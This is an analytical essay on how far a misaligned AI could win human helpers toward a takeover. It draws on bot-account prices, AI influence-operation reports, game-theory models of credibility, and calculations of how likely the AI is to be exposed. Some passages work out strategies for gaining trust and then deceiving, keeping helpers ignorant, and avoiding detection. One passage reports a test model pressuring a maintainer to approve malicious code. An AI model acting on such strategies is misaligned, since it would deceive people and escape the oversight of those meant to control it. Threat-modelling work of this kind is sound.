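*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the dealers' prices daily in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* lists average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers who track the prices,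 called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

Prices also differ between platforms. A verification for Meta cost $0.08 on average worldwide and one for X cost $0.10, while Telegram cost $0.89 and WhatsApp $1.02. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to a visible phone number, so a faker posing as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, someone can register in Russia and post about an American election without most readers realising. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp, probably because people running influence campaigns were buying. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

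The codes do not always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large dealer and over 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. Virtual phone numbers are cheap, but many platforms now recognise and block them. A physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's, but a dealer needs large banks of phones to run thousands of them. If a buyer pays 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, and 21 per cent succeed, each working account costs $1.24 on average.

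That is still very little money, but an AI posting under a false name depends on SIM cards and phones in somebody's building, and on some way to pay the dealer. Roozenbeek describes this dependence on hardware as a choke point, and his team thinks regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025.

A new account also has no followers. Dealers sell fake engagement too, and a 2022 study by one of the Cambridge researchers found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. Fake views can make a post look popular and may lead a platform to show it to more people, but the fake viewers themselves can't be persuaded.

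### How many people AI-run operations have reached

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people who misuse their models, including for covert influence operations, which spread political messages while hiding who is behind them. Both companies rate the results on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category One operation stays on one platform and finds no wider audience. A Category Two operation is on several platforms but has not spread into real communities there. Category Three operations have spread through several communities on several platforms, and Category Four operations have reached mainstream media.

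OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes something close to a natural experiment on reach. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

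One tweet reached about 2,600 times as many people as another that the same model wrote at the same moment. Persuasiveness varies much less. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI moved opinions less than three times as much as untrained people did. Their opinion scale ends at 100 points, so even a perfect persuader could have moved opinions at most about eight times as much as that AI did. An AI seeking large-scale influence would therefore usually gain more by reaching more people than by improving its arguments.

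Six tweets are a small sample, and follower counts do not fully explain reach. OpenAI (2025) described an operation that ran a TikTok channel called Newstop Africa, with an AI newsreader and about 1,900 followers. Its most popular video had 63,300 views and its least popular had 87. Because both videos were on the same account, the difference must have come from their content, TikTok's recommendations or luck. OpenAI saw no evidence that people shared the videos more widely.

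Many operations reached hardly anyone. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills. Most of their posts got little or no visible response, and OpenAI put the activity in Category One. Accounts in a related network that spread false claims about ChatGPT had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all. CyberScoop cautions that OpenAI is not a neutral party, since it wants to build data centres, and that engagement by outsiders is an imperfect measure of impact.

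Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which a company in Istanbul used Claude to build an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia. The service had voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies and about a thousand fake accounts on X, with software that made each account look established before using it. At X's average price, verifying a thousand accounts costs about $100. One request to the system was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had reached real communities, and rated it Category Two.

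Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes one exception, a commercial operation in which Claude ran more than 100 accounts and decided how each should respond to other people's posts. Those accounts reached tens of thousands of real accounts in many countries. OpenAI found that another operation's main account on X typically got around 10,000 views per tweet, but warned that all of the operation's engagement figures might be inflated because many of the comments on its posts came from the operation itself.

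Operators have reached more people by placing stories in outlets that already have an audience. One Russian user of ChatGPT ran Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. The largest had some 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three others had almost none. But African news websites published articles from the same operation under the name of an academic who appears not to exist, which raised the operation to the low end of Category Four. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that when OpenAI later compared several Russian and Iranian campaigns, those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. In their internal reports, the operatives claimed to have prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament.

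Propagandists with their own outlets reach people even more easily. Anthropic contrasts covert networks, which struggle to find real audiences, with four people who used Claude to write for Russian state media. Some of that text aired. The broadcaster already had an audience, and an AI could reach it only if someone who worked there helped, knowingly or not.

People do much of the work in some of these campaigns. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that a fake research centre in Latin America hired local researchers, who wrote much of what it published and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A campaign that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement appears to have involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

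The reports cover only operations that the companies caught, so one that quietly found a large audience might be missing. The operators were also human and mostly used models well short of the best available. A more capable AI might be better at building a following. The Chinese operators planned to build one by inventing believable people with daily lives, cultivating their accounts over time and paying for Facebook adverts. An AI could do all of this, but it would need money and patience.

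An AI that needs only a few helpers may not need a mass audience. The closest precedent in these reports is a scam. A group in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write social media adverts for a fake dating service, and aimed them at Indonesian men using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The adverts led to a flirtatious chatbot, which passed the men on to a mixture of human and automated chat on Telegram. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI concluded that the targeted adverts were probably a major reason people engaged. The scammers could work with anyone who clicked and had some money, whereas an AI that needs a particular engineer or officer has to get that person to answer.

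## Credibility: why a listener would believe

A person who answers an AI's message still needs a reason to believe it. Suppose a technician has orders to switch off the server an AI runs on, and the AI says the order is a mistake. The AI is trying to keep running, so it would say this whether or not the order was correct. A technician who realises this learns nothing from the message, however well the AI writes.

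Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it takes nothing from the speaker and commits them to nothing, and the listener can't verify any of it. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the subject, that such talk conveys no information if the speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth is. The ease of sending messages therefore helps an AI but also makes its messages less credible. If the AI had to give something up to lie about the order, the technician would have more reason to take the message seriously.

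### How much a biased adviser can say

Many conflicts of interest are milder than this. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a speaker can convey when the speaker and listener want similar but not identical things.

Suppose an AI advises a minister on what share of a budget to spend on data centres. The right share for the country, *θ*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the AI knows it. The minister chooses a share *a* and wants it to be close to *θ*, so the minister's loss is (*a* − *θ*)². The AI wants the share to be higher than *θ* by a fixed amount *b*, so its loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)². Both know *b*.

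The AI can't credibly give an exact figure. If *b* is 0.1 and the right share is 0.5, an AI that expected the minister to believe it would say 0.6. The minister knows this and would subtract 0.1. The AI would then say 0.7, the minister would subtract 0.2, and so on until the figure meant nothing.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the AI says only whether *θ* is below or above some cutoff *t*:

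1. A minister who hears "below" chooses the middle of that range, *t*/2. A minister who hears "above" chooses (1 + *t*)/2.
2. When *θ* is exactly *t*, the AI must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise it would do better to lie when *θ* is slightly to one side of *t*.
3. The share the AI wants at that point, *t* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between the minister's two choices, so *t* + *b* = 1/4 + *t*/2.
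4. This gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias *b* of 0.1, the AI can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the minister then spends 0.15 or 0.65. If *θ* is 0.25, the AI wants the minister to spend 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below 0.3". To send three different messages credibly, the AI would need a bias below 1/12, and to send ten it would need one below 1/180. The cutoff falls to zero when the bias reaches 0.25, and from that point the minister should believe nothing the AI says.

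Even the crude message helps the minister. Without advice, the minister's average loss is about 0.083. Hearing "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" reduces it by 63 per cent, to about 0.031. So it can be sensible to listen to an AI that is known to be somewhat biased. But an AI that wants to take over wants something that almost nobody else wants, and if people knew this, it would be in the position of the adviser with the large bias.

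Real people are more trusting than the model's minister. In the laboratory tests in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, players passed on less information as their interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But senders were more truthful than the theory implies, and receivers gave their messages more weight than it implies. In the experiment in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, such departures from the theory persisted when players could write ordinary sentences, which benefited senders more than receivers.

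### When the listener does not know the aim

The limits in Crawford and Sobel's model depend on the minister knowing the AI's bias. Suppose the minister instead believes that the AI wants exactly what the country needs. When the right share is 0.5, an AI with a bias of 0.1 says 0.6, and the minister spends 0.6. An AI with a bias of 0.25, which could say nothing credible when the minister knew its bias, says 0.75, and the minister spends 0.75.

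The limit does not apply to an AI that people believe shares their goals. Such an AI can persuade people without spending extra resources on each message because its aims are hidden. This suggests that a misaligned AI's power to persuade depends less on eloquence than on whether anyone has found out that it is misaligned.

An AI still has to gain people's trust before they will believe it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied cases where one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Someone becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or doing useful work, and at some point may benefit from using that reputation to deceive. A popular AI assistant builds this kind of record by doing its job. A misaligned one would have to behave just like an honest one until it had more to gain from a lie than from keeping its reputation.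 It might get only one chance, since people who caught one copy lying would have good reason to distrust the others.

A listener who is unsure of an AI's aims can also ask somebody else. Wolitzky describes an arrangement with two advisers who both know the truth. If they agree, the listener acts on what they say, and if they disagree, the listener does something both dislike, so neither gains by lying while the other is honest. This works only if the listener can take an action bad enough to deter both advisers. It offers little protection if the advisers are copies of one model with the same hidden aim, because they could settle on the same lie.

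Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when people do learn a chatbot's aim. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and presented it as outreach from a campaign for that policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, how it would persuade, and an order to conceal its goal.

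The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, by 13.1 points with a notice that it was an AI, and by only 6.3 points when people had read the instructions. The notice probably made no difference because at least 98 per cent of each group realised anyway that they were talking to an AI.

Halving the effect is a large change, in the direction that Crawford and Sobel's model implies. The researchers can't tell how much of the drop came from learning the chatbot's aim and how much from learning that it had orders to hide it. The remaining 6.3 points are not surprising either, because the chatbot argued with facts and evidence, which people can partly judge for themselves, so this was not pure cheap talk. But the participants learned the chatbot's aim because the researchers showed it to them. A misaligned AI would not volunteer its aim, and its developer might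 not know it.

### Whether it matters that the speaker is a machine

Readers of a written message often can't tell who wrote it, so a label could matter more there than in a chat. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its source. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Those labeled as AI-written moved opinions about one point less than those labeled as human-written, a difference that could easily be chance, and no less than those without a label. Older readers responded less well to the AI label. The researchers chose these policies because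 few people have firm views on them.

Other studies do find that people respond less favorably when told that AI was involved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that disclosing the use of AI reduced trust across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants.

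These results are compatible, because people's ratings of a message poorly predict whether it changes their minds. For example, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI that tended to flatter and agree with them. Warnings about this tendency slightly reduced their trust in the AI, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

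Using AI can also damage the reputation of whoever is behind it. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted either a human or a chatbot to contact people like them, either to inform them or to persuade them.

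In both countries, people found contact by chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale. They also thought worse of the organisation, by a similar amount, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, but they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. They were reacting to a description, and might feel differently after a good conversation. Still, being disliked for its methods would be a problem for an AI that needs people to keep working for it, though it may not be for a campaign that needs someone's vote only once.

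### Evidence that the speaker cannot change

A speaker with a known bias can still be persuasive if the listener knows how the evidence was produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants the right verdict. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence she acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions.

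The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. He chooses one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this even though she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

This works only because the prosecutor commits to a method of investigation and the law makes him report whatever it finds. If he could report anything he liked, he would report guilt in all 100 cases, so the judge would learn nothing from his reports and would acquit everyone. Frechette (2017) presented laboratory experiments in which unverifiable messages became more informative when senders could commit themselves in advance.

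Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several real settings where speakers can commit to revealing evidence whether or not it helps them. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A soft drink maker can hold a public taste test. In each case, somebody else enforces the commitment or the audience sees the result for itself.

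An AI inside a company or government might be able to use such arrangements. If officials asked it to design safety tests for other AIs and checked that it reported the results honestly, it would be in the prosecutor's position. It could choose a test that every safe system and some unsafe ones would pass. This would be much harder for an escaped AI, which would have no court or journal to vouch for its methods.

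### Promises and threats

A promise is also cheap talk unless something gives the speaker a reason to keep it. *Credibility*, a set of course notes on Dixit and Nalebuff's book *Thinking Strategically*, lists ways to make threats and promises believable, most of which use something the speaker already has. A contract needs a court that will enforce it and usually some property for the court to seize. Burning one's bridges means giving up a way to retreat, which the speaker must first have. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, the speaker can back up a message by destroying money, which requires having money, just as a bribe does.

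A speaker who owns nothing can still become credible in at least two ways. One is to build trust in small steps, as a builder and client do when the client pays after each stage of the work. An AI could ask for a small favour, do one in return, and then ask for a slightly larger one. The other is to earn a reputation. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a patient player who meets a series of short-term opponents, tells each one what it intends to do, and can become known for keeping its word. An AI that deals with millions of people could build such a reputation quickly.

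The record would only weakly support the promise that matters most here, that AIs will treat their helpers well after a takeover. People normally keep their word partly because others will stop dealing with them if they don't. After a takeover, by definition, people can't take the power back, so the AI would no longer need its helpers' trust. The helpers would have to believe that it would keep its promise without that incentive.

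Such a promise is worth roughly the chance that the takeover succeeds, times the chance that the AI then keeps its word, times the value of the reward. With a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of success, 10 per cent chance of payment and $10 million reward, the promise is worth $10,000 to a helper, and few engineers would risk prison for that. If the chance of success rose to 50 per cent, it would be worth $500,000. Such promises therefore become persuasive late, when the AI already has much of the power it wanted the helpers for.

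Threats have one advantage over promises because a threat that works never has to be carried out, but it still has to be believable. An AI that threatens to publish someone's private messages can prove that it has them by quoting one. To threaten an attack credibly, it needs weapons or access to somebody's computers. A threat to punish people after a takeover, like a promise to reward them, works only on those who expect the AI to win.

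### Whether an AI has anything to offer

A broader objection to the idea that an AI could talk its way to power is that people mostly do things for one another in return for something. An employer can offer wages, a politician can offer a job, and a friend can offer company. An AI with no money, position or body seems to have none of these. It is also easy to refuse, because a person can close the window and never hear from it again, whereas refusing a boss or a relative has consequences. Many prisoners are as clever and charming as their guards, but very few talk their way out.

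An AI can offer good advice, which is valuable in itself. Many people already pay for ChatGPT, and they get mostly words in return. Advice about an illness or a tax bill can be worth thousands of dollars to the person who gets it, and an AI can produce it with almost no resources.

Often the simplest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is good for them and show them why. Even a speaker with an obvious bias can be credible about which of two options is better. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it is, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI that needed help could credibly tell people which job would suit them best. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, though,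 because a seller who slightly preferred to sell one of the goods might simply recommend that one.

The weakness of this reply is that people who get good advice from a chatbot don't owe it anything. They either paid the company for the advice or got it free, and they could probably have got much the same advice from a rival's product. An AI can bargain only with help that people can't easily get elsewhere.

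A better reply is that an AI could arrange trades between other people. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* describes how Lyndon Johnson did this as leader of the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The post carried little formal power, and the two previous holders had both lost their seats. Committee places went largely by seniority, so many senators sat on committees they didn't particularly want. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradable. He learned what each senator wanted, persuaded them to exchange places, and gained influence with those he helped. He did the same with votes, campaign money and local projects.

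Many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson but still dealt with him. A senator who wanted a committee seat could see whether Johnson had delivered it. A broker therefore needs less credibility than an adviser, at least when each side can check what it gets.

An AI could broker trades on a far larger scale. Among 100 senators there are 4,950 possible pairs, and among a million people there are about 500 billion. An AI that knew what all of them wanted could search for trades that no human broker would find. Each trade might be good for both parties, even if both would prefer that the AI not become powerful. Someone who refused would lose the whole benefit of the deal and hardly slow the AI down. Competition might help, because rival AIs could offer better terms and leave each broker with a smaller cut. But this would fail if one AI got far enough ahead to keep the others out.

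An AI could have a lot to offer while owning nothing. But Johnson was a senator, with a vote and an office, and an AI broker would need to know what people want and have some way to approach them. The people it brought together would also be acting for the sake of seats, money or equipment that somebody had. Brokering therefore answers the objection that an AI has nothing to give, but the AI would be inducing people with other people's resources rather than moving them with words alone.

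### Trusting an argument and risking a career

An engineer who disobeys an order for an AI's sake could lose a career if the AI has misled them, while someone who changes their opinion in a survey would lose almost nothing. Let *G* be what the engineer gains by helping if the AI is telling the truth, including the satisfaction of having done right, and let *L* be what the engineer loses if it isn't. Helping makes sense only if the engineer's confidence that the AI is truthful exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 19 times *G*, the engineer has to be more than 95 per cent sure. For a survey respondent, *L* is close to zero, so very little confidence is enough.

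Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis gives a rough idea of how hard it is to convince a listener. A rational listener's confidence after hearing the evidence must, on average, equal their confidence beforehand. If they start with confidence *m* and need *p* to act, the probability that evidence will lead them to act is at most *m*/*p*. For the judge, this is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. For an engineer who starts out 1 per cent confident in the AI and needs to be 95 per cent confident, it is about 1 in 95. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating does better with such a listener, so an AI that can't commit to honest reporting will do no better and may do much worse.

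The ceiling applies to people who reason correctly and understand where the evidence came from, and the laboratory experiments suggest that many people are too trusting. The ceiling also depends heavily on how much the listener already trusts the AI. If the engineer has worked with the AI for years and is already 60 per cent confident that it is telling the truth, the ceiling rises from about 1 per cent to 63 per cent. Better arguments from the AI could not make as much difference to the first engineer as those years of reliable work.

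An AI can reduce the trust it needs by making its request look routine. The false captain of Köpenick got soldiers to obey him by wearing a uniform, and the AI in the British test of 2026 used fake identities. The listener already trusts the army or a colleague, and the impostor exploits that trust. This works only for requests that the real officer or colleague might plausibly make, and the deception can end as soon as somebody calls to check.

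## Time: fading effects, slow growth and the risk of discovery

Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions again within minutes of the conversation. An AI trying to take power would need its supporters for much longer. It would have to keep them while recruiting more, and someone might discover what it was doing in the meantime.

### How long a changed opinion lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments back for another survey. In the policy studies, 2,782 people rated their positions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the charity study received another £1 and chose again how much of it to give away. About four and a half months after the conversation,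 neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on giving.

The researchers registered the experiments in advance but not this follow-up, and the margin of error on AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points. But the results of shorter follow-ups are consistent with this one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of a chatbot's effect remained after one month. A similar share remained after five weeks for the chatbot that argued for in-state college tuition.

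Together, these results suggest that about 60 per cent of the effect fades in the first month and the rest fades much more slowly. If 60 per cent of what remained faded every month, only a ten-thousandth of the effect would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about a seventh. The studies used different models and issues, so these rates are rough.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements was at least as large after two weeks as it was immediately afterwards. The study had only about 50 participants, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies, though changes in moral judgements may last longer than changes in opinions on policy.

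### The cost of keeping a supporter

The gift card campaign costs $53 for each supporter who still agrees after five weeks. If the chatbot's initial effect of 13 percentage points shrinks to a seventh of its original size after ten months, the cost rises to about $140 per remaining supporter.

The AI could instead keep talking to people. Suppose it talks to the same million people every five weeks, at $2.64 per conversation, and each conversation restores the full effect. It would have 130,000 extra supporters just after each round and 50,000 just before the next. Ten rounds a year would cost about $26 million, or about $530 a year for each of the 50,000 supporters it would have at all times. A popular chatbot, which needs no adverts or gift cards, could do the same for about $10 per supporter. That is still cheap, but the AI would have to pay it every year and keep its access to these people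 the whole time.

Nobody knows whether a second conversation restores the effect of the first. It might persuade less, because people have already heard the best arguments, or more, because they have come to trust the speaker. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

Fading matters less when the AI wants people to do something they can't undo, such as vote. But a takeover also needs people who keep doing things, such as paying the rent on a data center, and they have to stay persuaded.

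Religious movements offer some evidence about this kind of commitment. The Spectator (1984), reviewing the sociologist Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church (the Moonies), reported that members flattered newcomers and never left them alone. Even so, of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop, only 10 per cent joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later.

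The church therefore still had about two in five of its recruits after two years, a much better result than the chatbots had after ten months. The comparison favors the church, since people who join a movement have already shown unusual interest in it. But its members also spent their days with other members, who presumably kept persuading them. Converts can do much of the work of keeping one another convinced, and they can also recruit others.

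### Growth through converts

Suppose that in each period a movement gains *g* new members for every member it already has, after allowing for those who leave. Starting from *N*₀ members, it has *N*₀(1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* periods. The time it takes to reach *N* members is therefore

*t* = ln(*N*/*N*₀) / ln(1 + *g*).

The sociologist Rodney Stark applied this idea to early Christianity in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). According to Turchin, in *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Stark guessed that there were about 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40 per cent a decade. The Ehrman Blog's *The Rate of Christian Growth* points out how modest this is: every ten Christians had to convert only four more people between them in ten years. Yet over 310 years it turns 1,000 people into about 34 million. That would be a majority of the Roman Empire, whose population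 was about 60 million according to Psephizo's *What will revival look like?*

At this rate, the number of Christians takes about 68 years to grow tenfold, whether from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 1 million to 10 million. So Christians remained a tiny share of the population for the first two centuries, although their percentage growth rate was never higher afterwards.

Stark's figures began as guesses, but they have held up fairly well. Turchin found that they closely matched estimates based on Christian names in Egyptian papyri, which Stark had not seen when he made his prediction. Data from a list of pagan and Christian office-holders in the fourth and fifth centuries also lay close to the same curve.

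Starting with more followers would not have helped Christianity much. According to the Ehrman Blog's *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, 20 followers in the year 30 would have had to grow by 56 per cent a decade to become 6 million by 312, and 40 followers by just under 53 per cent. The growth rate matters far more. A movement that doubled every year would go from ten members to ten million in about 20 years, and one that doubled every month would take about 20 months.

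Growth that fast is rare among movements that ask much of their members. Lofland and Stark's *Becoming a World Saver* describes a small American sect whose converts typically handed over their wages and spent all their spare time recruiting. By the end of 1964 it had little more than 150 adherents. Greil and Rudy's *What Have We Learned from Process Models* compares studies of conversion to different groups and concludes that only emotional bonds with members and intensive contact with them seemed indispensable. Forming those bonds and keeping up that contact takes a lot of somebody's time.

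When a reader asked whether Facebook might speed up religious conversion, Turchin doubted it, because people convert through close personal ties, not through newspapers, television or blogs. He may well be right about Facebook, but a chatbot can itself become a close tie, as Barnes suggests AI companions might.

### What an AI could speed up

In Stark's model, people convert other people, so a small movement can only grow slowly. An AI does not have this problem, because it can talk to everyone itself. If it held a million conversations at once, each lasting 14 minutes, it would average more than 10,000 every nine seconds, which is as many as a professional canvasser has in a whole career. It could talk to everyone on Earth in under three months, if they were all willing.

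This is a good reply about the persuader's time, which has limited every human movement and which an AI with enough computing power could more or less ignore. But listeners would still have to give their own time. Ten 14-minute conversations a year would take more than two hours of each supporter's attention, or 2.3 million hours for a million supporters.

Other delays don't shrink when the AI runs more conversations at once. If it takes six months to win an engineer's trust, an AI might work on a thousand engineers at the same time, but it would still need six months. If the plan needs a friendlier American president, the AI may have to wait up to four years for an election. A lieutenant it befriends today might command an army in 25 years. The AI could approach a general instead, but there are few generals, and they are harder to reach and have more to lose.

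A misaligned model inside a popular product may not have to wait as long, because its users already trust it, but it would still have to wait for the election.

### The chance of staying hidden

Let *d* be the chance that a single approach exposes the AI, either because the person reports it or because somebody else notices. If each approach carries this risk independently of the others, the AI is still hidden after *n* approaches with probability

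(1 − *d*)^*n*.

Suppose an AI wants 100 committed helpers and keeps 4 per cent of the people it approaches, as the Unification Church did with its workshop guests. It would have to approach about 2,500 people. If one approach in a thousand exposes it, its chance of staying hidden throughout is about 8 per cent. If one in ten thousand does, the chance is 78 per cent. With a million approaches, the risk of exposure per approach would have to be below about one in 1.4 million for the AI to have at least even odds of staying hidden.

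In reality the risks are linked. One report can put everyone else on their guard and make later approaches riskier for the AI, though people may dismiss a first report as a prank or a malfunction. But if a company's monitoring misses the first message of a certain kind, it will probably miss the next thousand as well.

An experiment on Reddit suggests that *d* can be low. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes the researchers' draft as saying that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. If none of the 1,783 comments gave the accounts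 away, *d* was probably below one in 600, since a higher figure would have led to exposure at least 95 per cent of the time.

That is not low enough for a large campaign, though the true figure may have been much lower. The comments were also an easy case, because they offered opinions on a forum for opinions and did not ask anyone to break a rule at work. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit banned all the accounts and threatened legal action once it learned of the experiment. An AI that depended on those accounts would have lost its means of persuasion all at once.

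In the cybersecurity test that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, the Anthropic model used its fake identities to press the maintainer of a real piece of public software to approve malicious code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff separately noticed unusual data leaving their systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. By then, agents had been acting against real people and organisations for three days, in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

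AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, and it warns that a few events under these conditions cannot show how likely this behaviour is elsewhere. It adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A more persuasive model might have got the approval, but network traffic raised the alarm, so better persuasion would not have prevented it. An AI can be exposed by any trace it leaves, as well as by the people it talks to.

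The people it wins over are a risk too, for as long as they know the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled the chance that one of *N* conspirators gives a secret away within *t* years, deliberately or by accident. If each has a probability *p* of doing so in any year, the chance of exposure is

1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the Tuskegee experiment, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. The lowest estimate was about four in a million. At that rate, a conspiracy's risk of discovery stays below 5 per cent if it has no more than about 2,500 members over 5 years, 1,257 over 10 or 502 over 25. The estimate from the FBI case was 60 times higher, which would reduce the 5-year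 limit to 42 members.

The estimates of *p* may be too high because all three secrets came out, and secrets that stay hidden can't be included. But Grimes made some assumptions that lower them, such as that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about the surveillance. The model leaves out discovery by outsiders. It also counts only people who know about the plot, so an AI could reduce the risk by keeping its helpers ignorant, as Karnofsky imagines. They might think, for example, that the servers belong to an ordinary company.

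An AI's speed is an advantage because it leaves less time for leaks. By Grimes's lowest estimate, 10,000 people who knew the plan would have about a 2 per cent chance of exposing it in six months, and a 33 per cent chance in ten years. If the AI could recruit them all at once and finish quickly, leaks would be a minor problem. But speed doesn't lower the risk that someone the AI approaches will expose the plan, because it has to approach just as many people. If it then has to wait for an election, it also has to keep its supporters persuaded, and each further conversation could expose the plan.

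Exposure would also make the AI's words less persuasive. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, its persuasive effect halved. Those people also argued back more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative and thought worse of the campaign behind it.

### Rivals with the same tools

The AI's opponents can produce messages as cheaply as it can, and a longer campaign gives them more time to notice it and reply.

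Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well a correction works after an AI has misled people. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and had the same model correct its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

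Opponents who stick to the truth would also lose little. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 11 points, about as much as before. But it raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before.

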